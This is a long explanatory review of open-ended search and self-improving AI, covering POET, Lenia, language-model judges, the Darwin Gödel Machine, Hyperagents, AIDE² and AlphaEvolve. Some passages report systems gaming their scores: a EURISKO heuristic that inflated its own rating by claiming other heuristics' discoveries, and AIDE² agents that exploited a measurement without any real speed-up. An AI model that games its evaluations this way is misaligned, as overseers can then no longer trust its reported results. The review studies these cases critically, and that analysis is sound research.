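Some newer archives have no fixed grid. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) describes unstructured archives, which only require solutions to be a minimum distance apart, and Cluster-Elites, which moves its cells as the search reveals which behaviours are possible. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) uses an archive that holds up to a set number of cells but has no outer edge. Suppose it has room for three cells, at positions 1, 2 and 6, and the search finds a solution at 9. The new solution is 3 away from its nearest neighbour, while the cells at 1 and 2 are only 1 apart, so it replaces one of them. The archive can keep expanding, but it loses detail in the areas it already covered, and somebody still has to choose what the positions measure.

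Archives can also stay mostly empty. *Loreley* (2026) applies quality-diversity search to whole software projects, using features that a statistical method extracts from the candidates. The final archives filled 14% to 17% of their cells. In one campaign on a compression program, all 167 plotted candidates fell into 13 of 64 cells. The empty cells might represent programs that the search failed to find or combinations of features that can't exist, and coverage doesn't distinguish the two. *Loreley* also warns that coverage is not evidence that the features separate candidates by how useful their future mutations will be, which is what matters for a stepping stone.

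### Mazes that evolve with their solvers

Novelty search and MAP-Elites search for new answers to a fixed problem. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) let the problems evolve too. They evolved a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it. The algorithm doesn't rank the mazes or the networks, and it needs neither an archive nor a description of behaviour. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful paths through them.

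Each new maze is an opportunity for a new solver, the kind of opportunity Chromaria lacked when its creatures couldn't see one another. This setup also makes the rock-paper-scissors cycles of direct competition less likely, because defeating every solver gives a maze no advantage.

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) identify two weaknesses. First, once a network has solved a maze, nothing pushes it to solve that maze well. Second, a new maze survives only if an existing network can solve it. A slightly harder maze that a network could master with a little practice is deleted at once, so difficulty can increase only by drift.

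Stanley and colleagues speculate that if this algorithm ran for a billion years, it might produce mazes the size of the solar system and robots that could solve them. They leave open whether that would satisfy their field's ambitions. In Taylor's terms, bigger mazes are exploratory novelty. The algorithm generates new problems itself, but people still decide that every problem is a maze.

### POET: obstacle courses and the walkers that cross them

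POET, which Wang and colleagues developed at Uber AI Labs, adds practice to this scheme. It keeps a list of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. The walker has four motorised joints, and the network receives 24 inputs about the walker's movements and the ground ahead. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

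A run starts with flat ground and a random network, then repeats three operations:

1. Generate courses. Every so often, POET copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and randomly changes their settings: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. It rejects a new course if the walker's first score on it is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones. When the list is full, the oldest pair leaves.
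2. Practise. For each course, POET tries 512 slightly altered versions of the paired network and shifts the network towards the versions that did well.
3. Transfer. At intervals, POET tests the networks from all the other courses on each course, both as they are and after one step of practice. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

One run shows why the third step helps. A walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a version of the course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept stumbling at first, but after several hundred more iterations it had learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the flat course, where it replaced the croucher. After 3,000 iterations of practice on flat ground, the upright walker scored 349. The researchers separately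 trained the original croucher on flat ground for as long, but it never learned to stand up and scored only 309.

Such transfers were common. In each of three long runs, POET tested agents from other courses about 19,000 times, and roughly half the time one of them replaced the course's current agent. To find out whether transfer was necessary, Wang and colleagues repeated the three runs without it. They called a course "extremely challenging" if its stumps were at least 1.2 times, its gaps at least 2 times and its roughness at least 4.5 times those in a standard difficult course. POET created and solved such courses in all three runs with transfer and in none without it.

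They also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved. On three courses with wide gaps, rough hills and high stumps, the best scores from five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. Training on a sequence of gradually harder courses usually worked for the easier targets but failed on the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET had used.

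This comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers chose the targets from among its successes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to solve any particular course somebody has in mind. The runs without transfer are stronger evidence, since POET could invent its own courses both with and without transfer. Each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

### What the ANNECS count showed

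A year later, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, reported that the original version runs out of ideas. They measured this with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, it is neither too hard nor too easy for the whole set of walkers from the run so far, including retired ones.
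- POET eventually solves it.

Courses that are impossible or that an old walker can already handle easily therefore don't count. If the line keeps rising, the system is still creating problems that it has to learn to solve.

The original POET's line flattened after about 20,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of settings that defined a course. Stumps can get taller and gaps wider, but the combinations that are both new and passable soon run out. The long runs in the first study stopped at 25,200 iterations, so this plateau would have been easy to miss.

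Enhanced POET replaces these settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. As this network gains nodes and connections, it can produce more intricate landscapes, in principle of any shape. POET had used the old settings to measure how different two courses were, so Enhanced POET needed another measure of novelty. It compares courses by how the walkers rank on each one.

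Suppose that on flat ground walker A does best, C comes second and B, which walks with one leg raised, comes last. A slightly bumpy course that produces the same order is at distance zero from flat ground, however different it looks. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg helps, and the order becomes B, A, C. Enhanced POET converts ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the scores for A, B and C are (0.5, −0.5, 0) on flat ground and (0, 0.5, −0.5) on the stump course, a distance of about 1.22. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours, as in novelty search, but nobody has to specify which features of the ground matter.

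The new measure is more general, but on the old type of course it needed about 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to reach the same variety and difficulty. A stricter rule for transfers offset part of this increase by cutting computation by a fifth. Under the old rule, transferred agents had often won by luck, and the stricter rule reduced the rate of successful takeovers from about 50% to 22%.

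With all these changes, ANNECS rose almost steadily for the full 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Invention therefore lasted at least three times as long as in the original. The figures are medians of five runs. Each run took about 12 days on 750 cores, or about 9,000 core-days, compared with 2,560 core-days for a long run in the first study.

The comparison changed the courses, the novelty measure and the transfer rule at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the courses. But when Wang and colleagues tried the other two changes separately on the old type of course, each produced about the same variety and difficulty as before, and only the amount of computation differed. The richer courses are therefore the most likely reason for the longer run.

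Wang and colleagues asked whether Enhanced POET was also petering out, "just more slowly". They attribute the late slowdown to harder courses taking longer to master, not to a shortage of new ones, but they don't show the data for this. They still expect the line to flatten eventually, once POET has generated every landscape that such a walker can physically cross. They think the algorithm is arguably unbounded and the domain sets the limit. The record is too short to test that, just as 20,000 generations of bacteria were too few to show whether fitness had a ceiling.

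ANNECS also doesn't measure the size of each novelty. A landscape that no earlier walker had mastered adds one to the count, whether it demands a new way of moving or only a slightly longer jump. Every landscape was still a line of ground, and every walker had the same two legs and a network of the same size. Enhanced POET is still the clearest case of a remedy that worked, because the researchers identified a probable cause of stagnation and changed it, and invention continued well past the old stopping point. But the change came from people, since POET had no way to improve how it described the obstacle courses it invented.

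### More room and more computing power

Ray had predicted that a larger Tierra would stagnate like the small one. Alastair Channon measured the effect of extra room in Geb, the digital world that passed the activity tests. He used an idea from the computer scientist David Ackley, who calls a system *indefinitely scalable* if it supports open-ended growth in computing "without requiring substantial re-engineering". Every simulation hits some limit, if only the computer's memory, so the practical question is whether raising the limit always lets the system achieve more.

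In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon varied two limits, the side length of the square world ($L$, from 10 to 80) and the maximum number of neurons per agent ($m$, from 20 to 160). He ran each combination 20 times. He measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes that helped build its neural network, and recorded the highest count in the population.

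Raising either limit alone soon stopped helping. Raising both together kept increasing complexity across the whole range he tested. One formula that fitted the results closely simplifies to

$$C = a + b \log\frac{Lm}{L+m},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $L$ stays at 20, the fraction is 10 when $m$ is 20 and about 17.8 when $m$ is 160, but it can never reach 20 however large $m$ becomes. If both limits double, so does the fraction, and it can keep doubling for ever.

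Because of the logarithm, though, each doubling of both limits adds only the same fixed amount to complexity. Ten doublings would need a neuron limit about 1,000 times higher and a world with room for about a million times as many agents, and the existing runs had already taken years. Channon thinks this rate would be enough to evolve more complex behaviour than anyone has yet seen in artificial life, but that complexity like nature's will almost certainly need a faster kind of growth, which nobody knows how to achieve.

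*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites this result as evidence that a lack of computing power at least partly holds artificial life back. "Partly" is accurate because more computing power removed a ceiling on invention in Geb, but invention still kept slowing down. Removing the ceiling also required the researcher to raise the right limits together. Someone who had enlarged only the world would have concluded that scale doesn't help.

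Lenia shows what can happen when a large world contains an easy way to win. It is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update according to their neighbours' states. Its cells take continuous values, unlike those in the Game of Life. Some patterns in Lenia hold together, move and copy themselves. In *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, Chan (2023) built a Lenia world of 512 by 1,024 cells in which different regions could carry different genes, so patterns could compete and evolve without a separate program to select them.

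Mutation sometimes produced patterns that spread without limit and wiped out everything else. To discourage them, Chan added a penalty modelled on a lack of oxygen, which disrupted the inside of any pattern that grew too thick. He then tried four combinations of settings:

| Penalty for spreading | Mutation rate | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Normal | Copies of the first pattern filled the world, with no sign of further evolution |
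| Off | High | A period of diverse patterns, then a flickering "goo" with no separate individuals |
| On | Normal | Some interesting variants, then extinction or a takeover by patterns that grow in lines |
| On | High | A quick takeover by sturdier patterns that grow in lines |

The line-growing patterns had got around the penalty, much as Ofria's organisms had his test. Chan concludes that he did not achieve open-ended evolution, mainly because expanding patterns destroyed the earlier diversity. He suggests conserving mass, so that a pattern can't grow from nothing. In one unpublished run of a variant with that rule, in a world about twice as large, 144 species competed until a few species and alliances dominated.

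Chan had been trying to reproduce an earlier success with Lenia, in which a person or a separate program picked which patterns to save and mutate, sometimes because they looked interesting. The underlying rules also changed at one point. One lineage developed swarming, specialised parts and something resembling communication between cells. Some of these traits appeared in the large world but didn't last. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to human taste, but the contrast raises the question of whether a machine could judge which patterns are interesting.

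### AI models as judges of what is interesting

POET selects new courses that are suitably difficult and unlike earlier ones, but a task can meet both conditions and still be dull. An agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can usefully practise collecting three, then four, and never move on to anything else. In 2023 Jenny Zhang and colleagues proposed OMNI, which uses a language model to filter out such tasks. OMNI first estimates which tasks the agent is getting better at. It then tells the model what the agent can already do, asks which of the remaining tasks would be interesting, and concentrates training on those. Agents trained this way learned more than agents trained on random tasks or on tasks chosen by learning progress alone.

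OMNI chose among tasks that its designers had made possible. A successor, OMNI-EPIC (2024), also has the language model write the code for new tasks. This loosens the limit that stopped the original POET, because code can describe far more than stumps and gaps. People still supply the judge and the physics simulator that runs the code.

ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to artificial life. It searches for the rules of a world instead of evolving creatures in one. For each candidate set of rules, it runs the simulation, takes pictures, and uses a vision model to convert each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. It can then look for worlds that match a written description, a collection of worlds that differ from one another, or a world that keeps producing pictures unlike all its earlier ones. This last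 search amounts to novelty search with the vision model describing behaviour. ASAL found patterns in Lenia that researchers hadn't seen before.

A high score for continuing change reflects only change that the vision model can detect during the test run. A world could score highly with a constantly changing display and no adaptation. ASAL++, a 2025 extension, adds a second model that generates the next evolutionary target based on what a Lenia world has produced. People no longer need to write the targets, but the supply of new ones now depends on what the second model can generate.

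*QD-Rec* (October 2026) evolves an archive of recommendations, using a language model to judge whether each candidate is new by comparing it with the most similar entries. In eight scenarios, the archive kept growing, but its diversity, measured as the average distance in meaning between pairs of entries, changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. *QD-Rec* says the likely reason is that the judge kept admitting distinct ideas within the range the archive already covered.

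Later entries can be new even when the average distance stays flat. If ideas are points on a line, an archive with entries at 0, 5 and 10 has an average distance of about 6.7 between pairs. Adding entries at 2.5 and 7.5 lowers the average to 5, even though both are new. But an archive that kept spreading outwards would show a rising average, and this one didn't. Invention therefore seems to continue if researchers count entries, but to level off within the first hundred or so evaluations if they measure spread.

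## What happens when a system can change its own way of improving?

POET could invent obstacle courses but not a better way to describe them, so its designers had to supply one. The obvious next step is to let a system rewrite its own way of describing problems, along with the procedure it uses to make changes. Researchers have tried this since the early 1980s, first with rules and evolving programs and more recently with agents built on language models. These systems are the closest precedent for recursive self-improvement.

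For each system, we need to know whether anyone showed that the improved version was better at making the next improvement. A rising score alone doesn't show that.

### A test for recursive gain

Call the part of a system that proposes changes the improver, and suppose a loop has turned improver $M_0$ into $M_1$. To compare them, freeze both, so that neither changes during the test. Give each the same agent $A$ to work on, the same budget $B$, and a set of tasks $D$ that played no part in producing $M_1$. The gain from an improver $M$ is then

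$$G(M) = \text{score}_D(\text{best agent } M \text{ makes from } A \text{ within } B) - \text{score}_D(A).$$

There is recursive gain if $G(M_1)$ exceeds $G(M_0)$ by more than repeated runs vary through luck.

Suppose $A$ scores 40, $M_0$ raises it to 50 and $M_1$ raises it to 55. $M_1$ is the better improver because its gain is 15 and $M_0$'s is 10. If $M_1$ had instead raised another agent from 60 to 65, its gain of 5 would have looked worse, although improvements may be harder to find at that level. The budget has to be equal in money or tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), because $M_1$ might otherwise produce a larger gain by spending more on each attempt. New tasks are necessary because $M_1$ may have stored tricks that work only on the old ones.

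Passing this test once would show that a system had become a better improver, but not that its progress would accelerate. Suppose each improver is 10% better than the last, but any given improver's gains shrink by 20% each round because the easy improvements have gone. Each round then adds $1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$ times as much as the one before. If the first round adds 10 points, the total can never exceed $10/(1-0.88)$, or about 83 points, even though the improvers keep getting better.

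### EURISKO, whose rules rewrote rules

In 1981 Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that worked by heuristics, or rules of thumb. It could create, modify and rate heuristics, including those it used to do this. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, recounts its best-known success. EURISKO designed fleets for the space war game Traveller TCS, simulated battles and revised the fleets that lost. It won the American national championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

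One heuristic in EURISKO raised its rating almost to the maximum by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a discovery. Karl Sims's falling creatures exploited a score in a similar way, but the damage could spread further in EURISKO because ratings influenced which heuristics the program used to find new ones.

In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation for EURISKO's limits. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. Similar changes to the code for heuristics almost always made them useless, because Lisp doesn't suit heuristics in the same way. Lenat got further by designing a new language that split each heuristic into dozens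 of labelled parts, so that small changes could again produce something useful. EURISKO could rewrite its own heuristics, but how well it did so depended on a language that Lenat had designed.

The tournament wins show that EURISKO's rules were good at designing fleets, but not that its later rules were better than its early ones at producing rules.

### Programs that build their own offspring

In ordinary genetic programming, the researcher writes the routine that mutates programs. In *autoconstructive evolution*, which Lee Spector introduced in 2001, each program instead contains the code that builds its offspring, so the way offspring differ from their parents can evolve. Tierra's programs also copied themselves, but they relied on random errors for variation.

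This freedom creates a new way to stagnate. For a program that already scores well, the safest way to reproduce is to make an exact copy, and a population of perfect copiers never improves. Spector and his colleagues therefore added rules that rejected offspring that did not vary enough. In 2016 they reported that a version with such rules had solved a hard programming problem that earlier versions had not. Data from single successful runs suggested that the methods of variation had also evolved, but the researchers called this evidence anecdotal. It did not include a comparison of early and late methods on a new problem.

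### When selection makes a population worse at improving

The mutation rate is about the simplest part of an improvement process that a system could control, since it is a single number. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured which fixed rate made populations of digital organisms adapt fastest, then let the rate evolve. Even under favourable conditions, the evolved rates were always far below the best fixed rate. Populations held at a high rate adapted considerably faster in the long run than populations whose rates evolved.

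When mutation rates could evolve, they settled too low for long-term adaptation on rugged landscapes, where a population may have to pass through worse forms to reach better ones, but not on smooth landscapes. Clune and colleagues explain that a low rate has the short-term benefit of avoiding harmful mutations, but limits later adaptation.

Selection can quickly remove a line with a high mutation rate. Suppose two lines of organisms are equally fit, but mutations ruin 2% of one line's offspring and 20% of the other's. In each generation, the high-mutation line leaves 0.80 healthy offspring for every 0.98 that the other leaves. After ten generations, its size relative to the other line falls to $(0.80/0.98)^{10}$, or about 13% of its starting value, and after fifty it falls to about one part in 25,000. If the next big improvement usually takes fifty generations to find, the high-mutation line,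 which is more likely to find it, will probably have died out first. On a smooth landscape, improvements come soon enough to make up for the damage.

Selection can also push the mutation rate too high. According to the University of New Mexico's *Mutation Rate Evolution*, a lineage with a high mutation rate benefits as soon as it acquires a useful mutation, and the high rate spreads along with that mutation. The advantage of a low rate builds up slowly, as a lineage sheds its harmful mutations. Selection for short-term gains can therefore raise or lower the rate, depending on which effect comes first.

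The Avida populations became worse at improving when their mutation rates could evolve, as a comparison with fixed rates showed. An AI agent that edits itself faces a similar risk if the loop keeps whichever version currently scores best. Jeff Clune, who led the mutation-rate study, was later a senior author of a paper on a system designed partly to avoid this risk.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

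The name comes from *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to look for a better one. Any rewrite it makes is therefore the best possible, within the limits of what can be proved.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that such proofs are impossible in practice. Nobody can prove, for example, that an extra search tool will help a language model write code. They replaced the proof with a test score, and added an archive so that the search would not depend on its current best agent. The system starts with one coding agent, made of a fixed language model and some simple code around it, and repeats four steps:

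1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Diagnose. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. Edit. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. Test. The child tries ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, whatever its score.

If $\alpha$ is the share of tasks an agent solves and $n$ is how many working children it already has, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

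$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. One that solves 40% and has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the weaker, unexplored agent.

Each run lasted 80 rounds. A run on SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real software projects, took about two weeks. Polyglot tests coding in several programming languages.

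| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent makes the next change | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-editing: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The Polyglot figures come from a subset of fifty tasks. On the whole benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, probably because the loop had selected for success on those fifty.

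Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Similarly, the winning lineage in Avida went through harmful mutations before it evolved EQU. The version that always edits the top scorer follows the approach of SICA, an earlier self-editing agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies saturation as SICA's critical negative result.

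The last row is more relevant to recursion. When the starting agent made every change, the scores rose early and then tapered off, ending 10 or 11 points below the full system. In the full system, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing. This suggests that evolved agents break their own code less often, but the higher figure can't come from self-editing alone, because the figure was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents edited themselves too.

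This is indirect evidence that the agents became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of rounds but not the cost, and compared the versions on the benchmarks that had guided the search. They assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, since editing its own code is a coding task. That is reasonable for the third step, but a separate model that the loop never improves handles the second step, deciding what to change.

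Some of the improvements also depended on the model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used in the search, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With the same replacement, the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8%, barely above the starting agent's 35.6%.

### High scorers with disappointing descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, challenged the assumption that agents that code well are also good at improving themselves. They found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. According to The Decoder's summary, high scores often fail to predict whether an agent can keep improving over several generations.

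Their remedy is to judge an agent by its whole family. An agent's *clade* consists of the agent and all its descendants, and its clade score is the share of tasks that they pass between them:

$$CMP = \frac{\text{passes in the clade}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures in the clade}}.$$

Suppose agent X passes 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants pass 40 of 100, while agent Y passes 22 of 50 and its descendants pass 68 of 100. X has the better individual score, 60% to 44%, but Y has the better clade score, which combines an agent's results with its descendants', 60% to 47%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose Y to produce the next child. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's true clade score would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's ideal machine.

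In practice, the system has to estimate these scores from the descendants produced so far. If an agent has no children, the system has only that agent's own score, so it must use part of its budget on descendants before it can tell whether the lineage is promising. Avida's populations had no equivalent of this measure, which credits an agent for its descendants' results.

A high clade score still doesn't establish recursive gain. Y's descendants might do well because Y is good at editing code, or because Y's own code has a flaw that is easy to fix. Telling these explanations apart would require having X and Y each improve the same third agent.

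The clade score also changes which agent the loop edits, but not how it makes the edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) criticizes the whole family of systems on this point, arguing that researchers had improved the archive and the choice of parents, but each edit still drew on a single agent's attempt at a single task. The paper proposes comparing results across tasks and lineages before each edit.

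### Hyperagents and the clearest positive result

Outside coding, an agent's skill at a task may have nothing to do with its skill at rewriting itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hyperagents* that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code. Their system builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and combines two agents in one program: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including its own code.

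The starting program was simple. Its task agent sent the task to a language model and returned the reply. Its meta agent received the locations of the code and earlier results, along with the number of rounds left, and could change any of the code. The system ran for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

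The system built tools to help itself improve. One recorded scores across generations and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored diagnoses and plans. In one entry, the system noted that the latest reviewer accepted 94% of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far, and in the next it described stricter rules to try.

Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment close to the test for recursive gain. They froze the original meta agent and the evolved ones, and had them improve task agents for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each could produce up to fifty new task agents. They also swapped the starting task agents, to find out which half of the program mattered:

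| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median gain in five runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

After changing itself, the system was much better at making improvements on a new task. Almost all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. Meta agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the researchers had adapted by hand to the two earlier tasks, produced no improvement on the new one.

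The original meta agent was a very weak baseline, though. The original task agent scored zero because its replies were in the wrong format, and in a typical run the original meta agent failed to fix even that in fifty attempts. The result therefore shows a poor improver becoming a working one, which may be much easier than making a good improver better. The comparison also gave the meta agents equal numbers of attempts, but one that keeps records and reads them may use more compute on each attempt.

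In a longer run, where both the original and the evolved programs could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the original reached 0.610 and the evolved 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant. The head start may have helped the evolved program reach the same level sooner without raising that level. Higher scores were possible on this test, since an evolved meta agent given a grader designed by people raised the score from 0.670 to 0.700.

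Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. The tasks, the language model and the grading stayed fixed, and so did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

### Replacing an exhausted evaluator

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, the Cambridge group behind the Red Queen Gödel Machine, wanted to change the fixed grading. They report reaching the ceiling they warn about in their own experiments. When they ran a long search with a fixed evaluator, the candidates eventually all looked about equally good, and the search stalled.

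*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method, which divides a search into periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one fixed evaluator grades all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search breeds rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have already graded. The best rival becomes the evaluator for the next epoch.

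The method compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, set so that there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is higher. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples has an estimate of about 0.53, while one that is right on 70 of 100 has about 0.62. The second ranks higher despite its lower success rate because it was tested on more examples.

When the system replaces an evaluator, it deletes every score that depended on the old one. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement. The system has to grade some agents again after deleting their scores, so it replaces evaluators less often as the search goes on. If each epoch ends after twice as many evaluations as the last, the extra grading is at most about twice the total budget.

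The clearest gain came on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. Two searches used the same fixed tests, and one also used an evolving code reviewer. After equal spending, they were about level. The search without the reviewer then found no better agent for the rest of its run, and its best agent passed 75.0% of unseen tasks. The search with the reviewer kept improving, and its best agent passed 82.1%.

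The results for proof writing were more mixed. A prover evolved alongside an evolving grader averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for one evolved under a fixed grader and 4.07 for a pipeline built by people. The standard error on each figure was about 0.4, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The human-built pipeline earned full marks more often than the evolved prover, and the evolved prover's lead in average score disappears if the evolved grader is left off the judging panel.

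Changing the tasks can have a similar effect to changing the evaluator. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions for a walking robot, and the system gradually enlarged an obstacle in the robot's path. All five searches produced an agent that could also teach the robot to jump, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same.

The experiments give good evidence that a fixed evaluator can stall a search and that a changing one can extend it. They don't establish whether the agents became better at making improvements. The meta agent could edit itself, but the experiments compare whole searches, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from better editing.

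### AIDE² and the missing ancestor

AIDE², which kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites in eight days, is the only system here whose designers named and ran a test for recursive gain on AI research itself. The loop raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent.

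One of the loop's inventions was a remedy for stagnation. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and every five steps it continues its best solution under a different strategy. The outer loop, which chose between versions of the agent, did not use this remedy and kept building only on the best version so far. Another invention was meant to avoid lucky high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on later runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

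The loop did not repeat EURISKO's failure, at least by Srikanth and colleagues' measure. On 38 tests involving code for graphics chips, the agent exploited a measurement without producing a real speed-up in 32% of cases, down from 55%. The researchers had graded agents on hidden data partly to limit this risk.

In their ignition test, a discovered agent and the human-built one finished almost level as proposers. The human-built agent had guided the discovered agent's evolution from a stripped-down program. The test didn't include that program as a proposer, so the near-tie is hard to interpret. Self-editing may have turned a poor improver into one as good as two years of engineering could produce, or the stripped-down program may already have been just as good at proposing rewrites.

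There may also have been little room for the scores to improve. Both sides ended at about 0.78, as did the main run. If that is near the highest score possible on these tasks, a better improver would reach it sooner but could not exceed it. The discovered agent's faster progress in the test would fit this explanation, though it could also be luck.

### How much recursion has anyone shown?

| System | What it could change | Did it become a better improver? |
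|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics | Not shown; one rule inflated its own rating |
| Autoconstructive evolution | How programs vary their offspring | Anecdotal signs |
| Avida | Its mutation rate | No, it became worse on rugged landscapes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Indirect evidence, in coding only |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Not isolated from other causes |
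| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the meta agent's | Yes, against a very weak original |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The same, and the evaluator | Not isolated from other causes |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Inconclusive |

Two reviews from September 2026 judge this record differently. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but they do not conclude that systems can reliably accelerate. Huxiu finds insufficient public evidence of any recursive gain. The *Hyperagents* experiment favours the first view because it froze the improvers and tested them on a new task, but it covers only one step from a very low starting point.

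A stronger experiment would start with a competent improver, give the systems being compared equal budgets, leave plenty of room for higher scores, and follow several generations. This would be slow and expensive. AIDE² took eight days to grade about 100 agents. Testing five generations of improver, with ten runs of fifty steps for each, would mean grading 2,500 agents, which would take about 200 days at the same rate unless the runs were done in parallel. Srikanth and colleagues had already found it too expensive to add more runs to a test of 300 steps.

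## Do today's AI research loops stall?

Few AI research loops rewrite the method they use to improve. Most are product loops, and their developers leave the language model fixed or at most retrain it on the results. Such a loop could still improve its product for a long time if the model kept producing useful ideas.

### What AlphaEvolve has achieved

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind launched in May 2025, is the most prominent loop of this kind. An expert supplies a way to score programs automatically. A Gemini language model then proposes changes to a program's code, evaluators run and score each version, and later proposals build on the versions that did well (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve is thus an evolutionary search in which a model that can read the code replaces random mutation.

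One of its first uses saved 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed results in many other fields, including these:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting genetic variants from DNA sequences | 30% fewer errors |
| Finding workable solutions to a power-grid problem | Success rose from 14% to over 88% |
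| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | A tenth of the error of earlier designs |
| Surplus data written by Google's Spanner database | 20% less |
| Training a large model at Klarna, a payments company | Twice as fast |

AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of data that a computer can reach quickly), a job that had taken people months. Google built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into the next generation of its AI chips. In July 2026, Google made the system generally available to cloud customers, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

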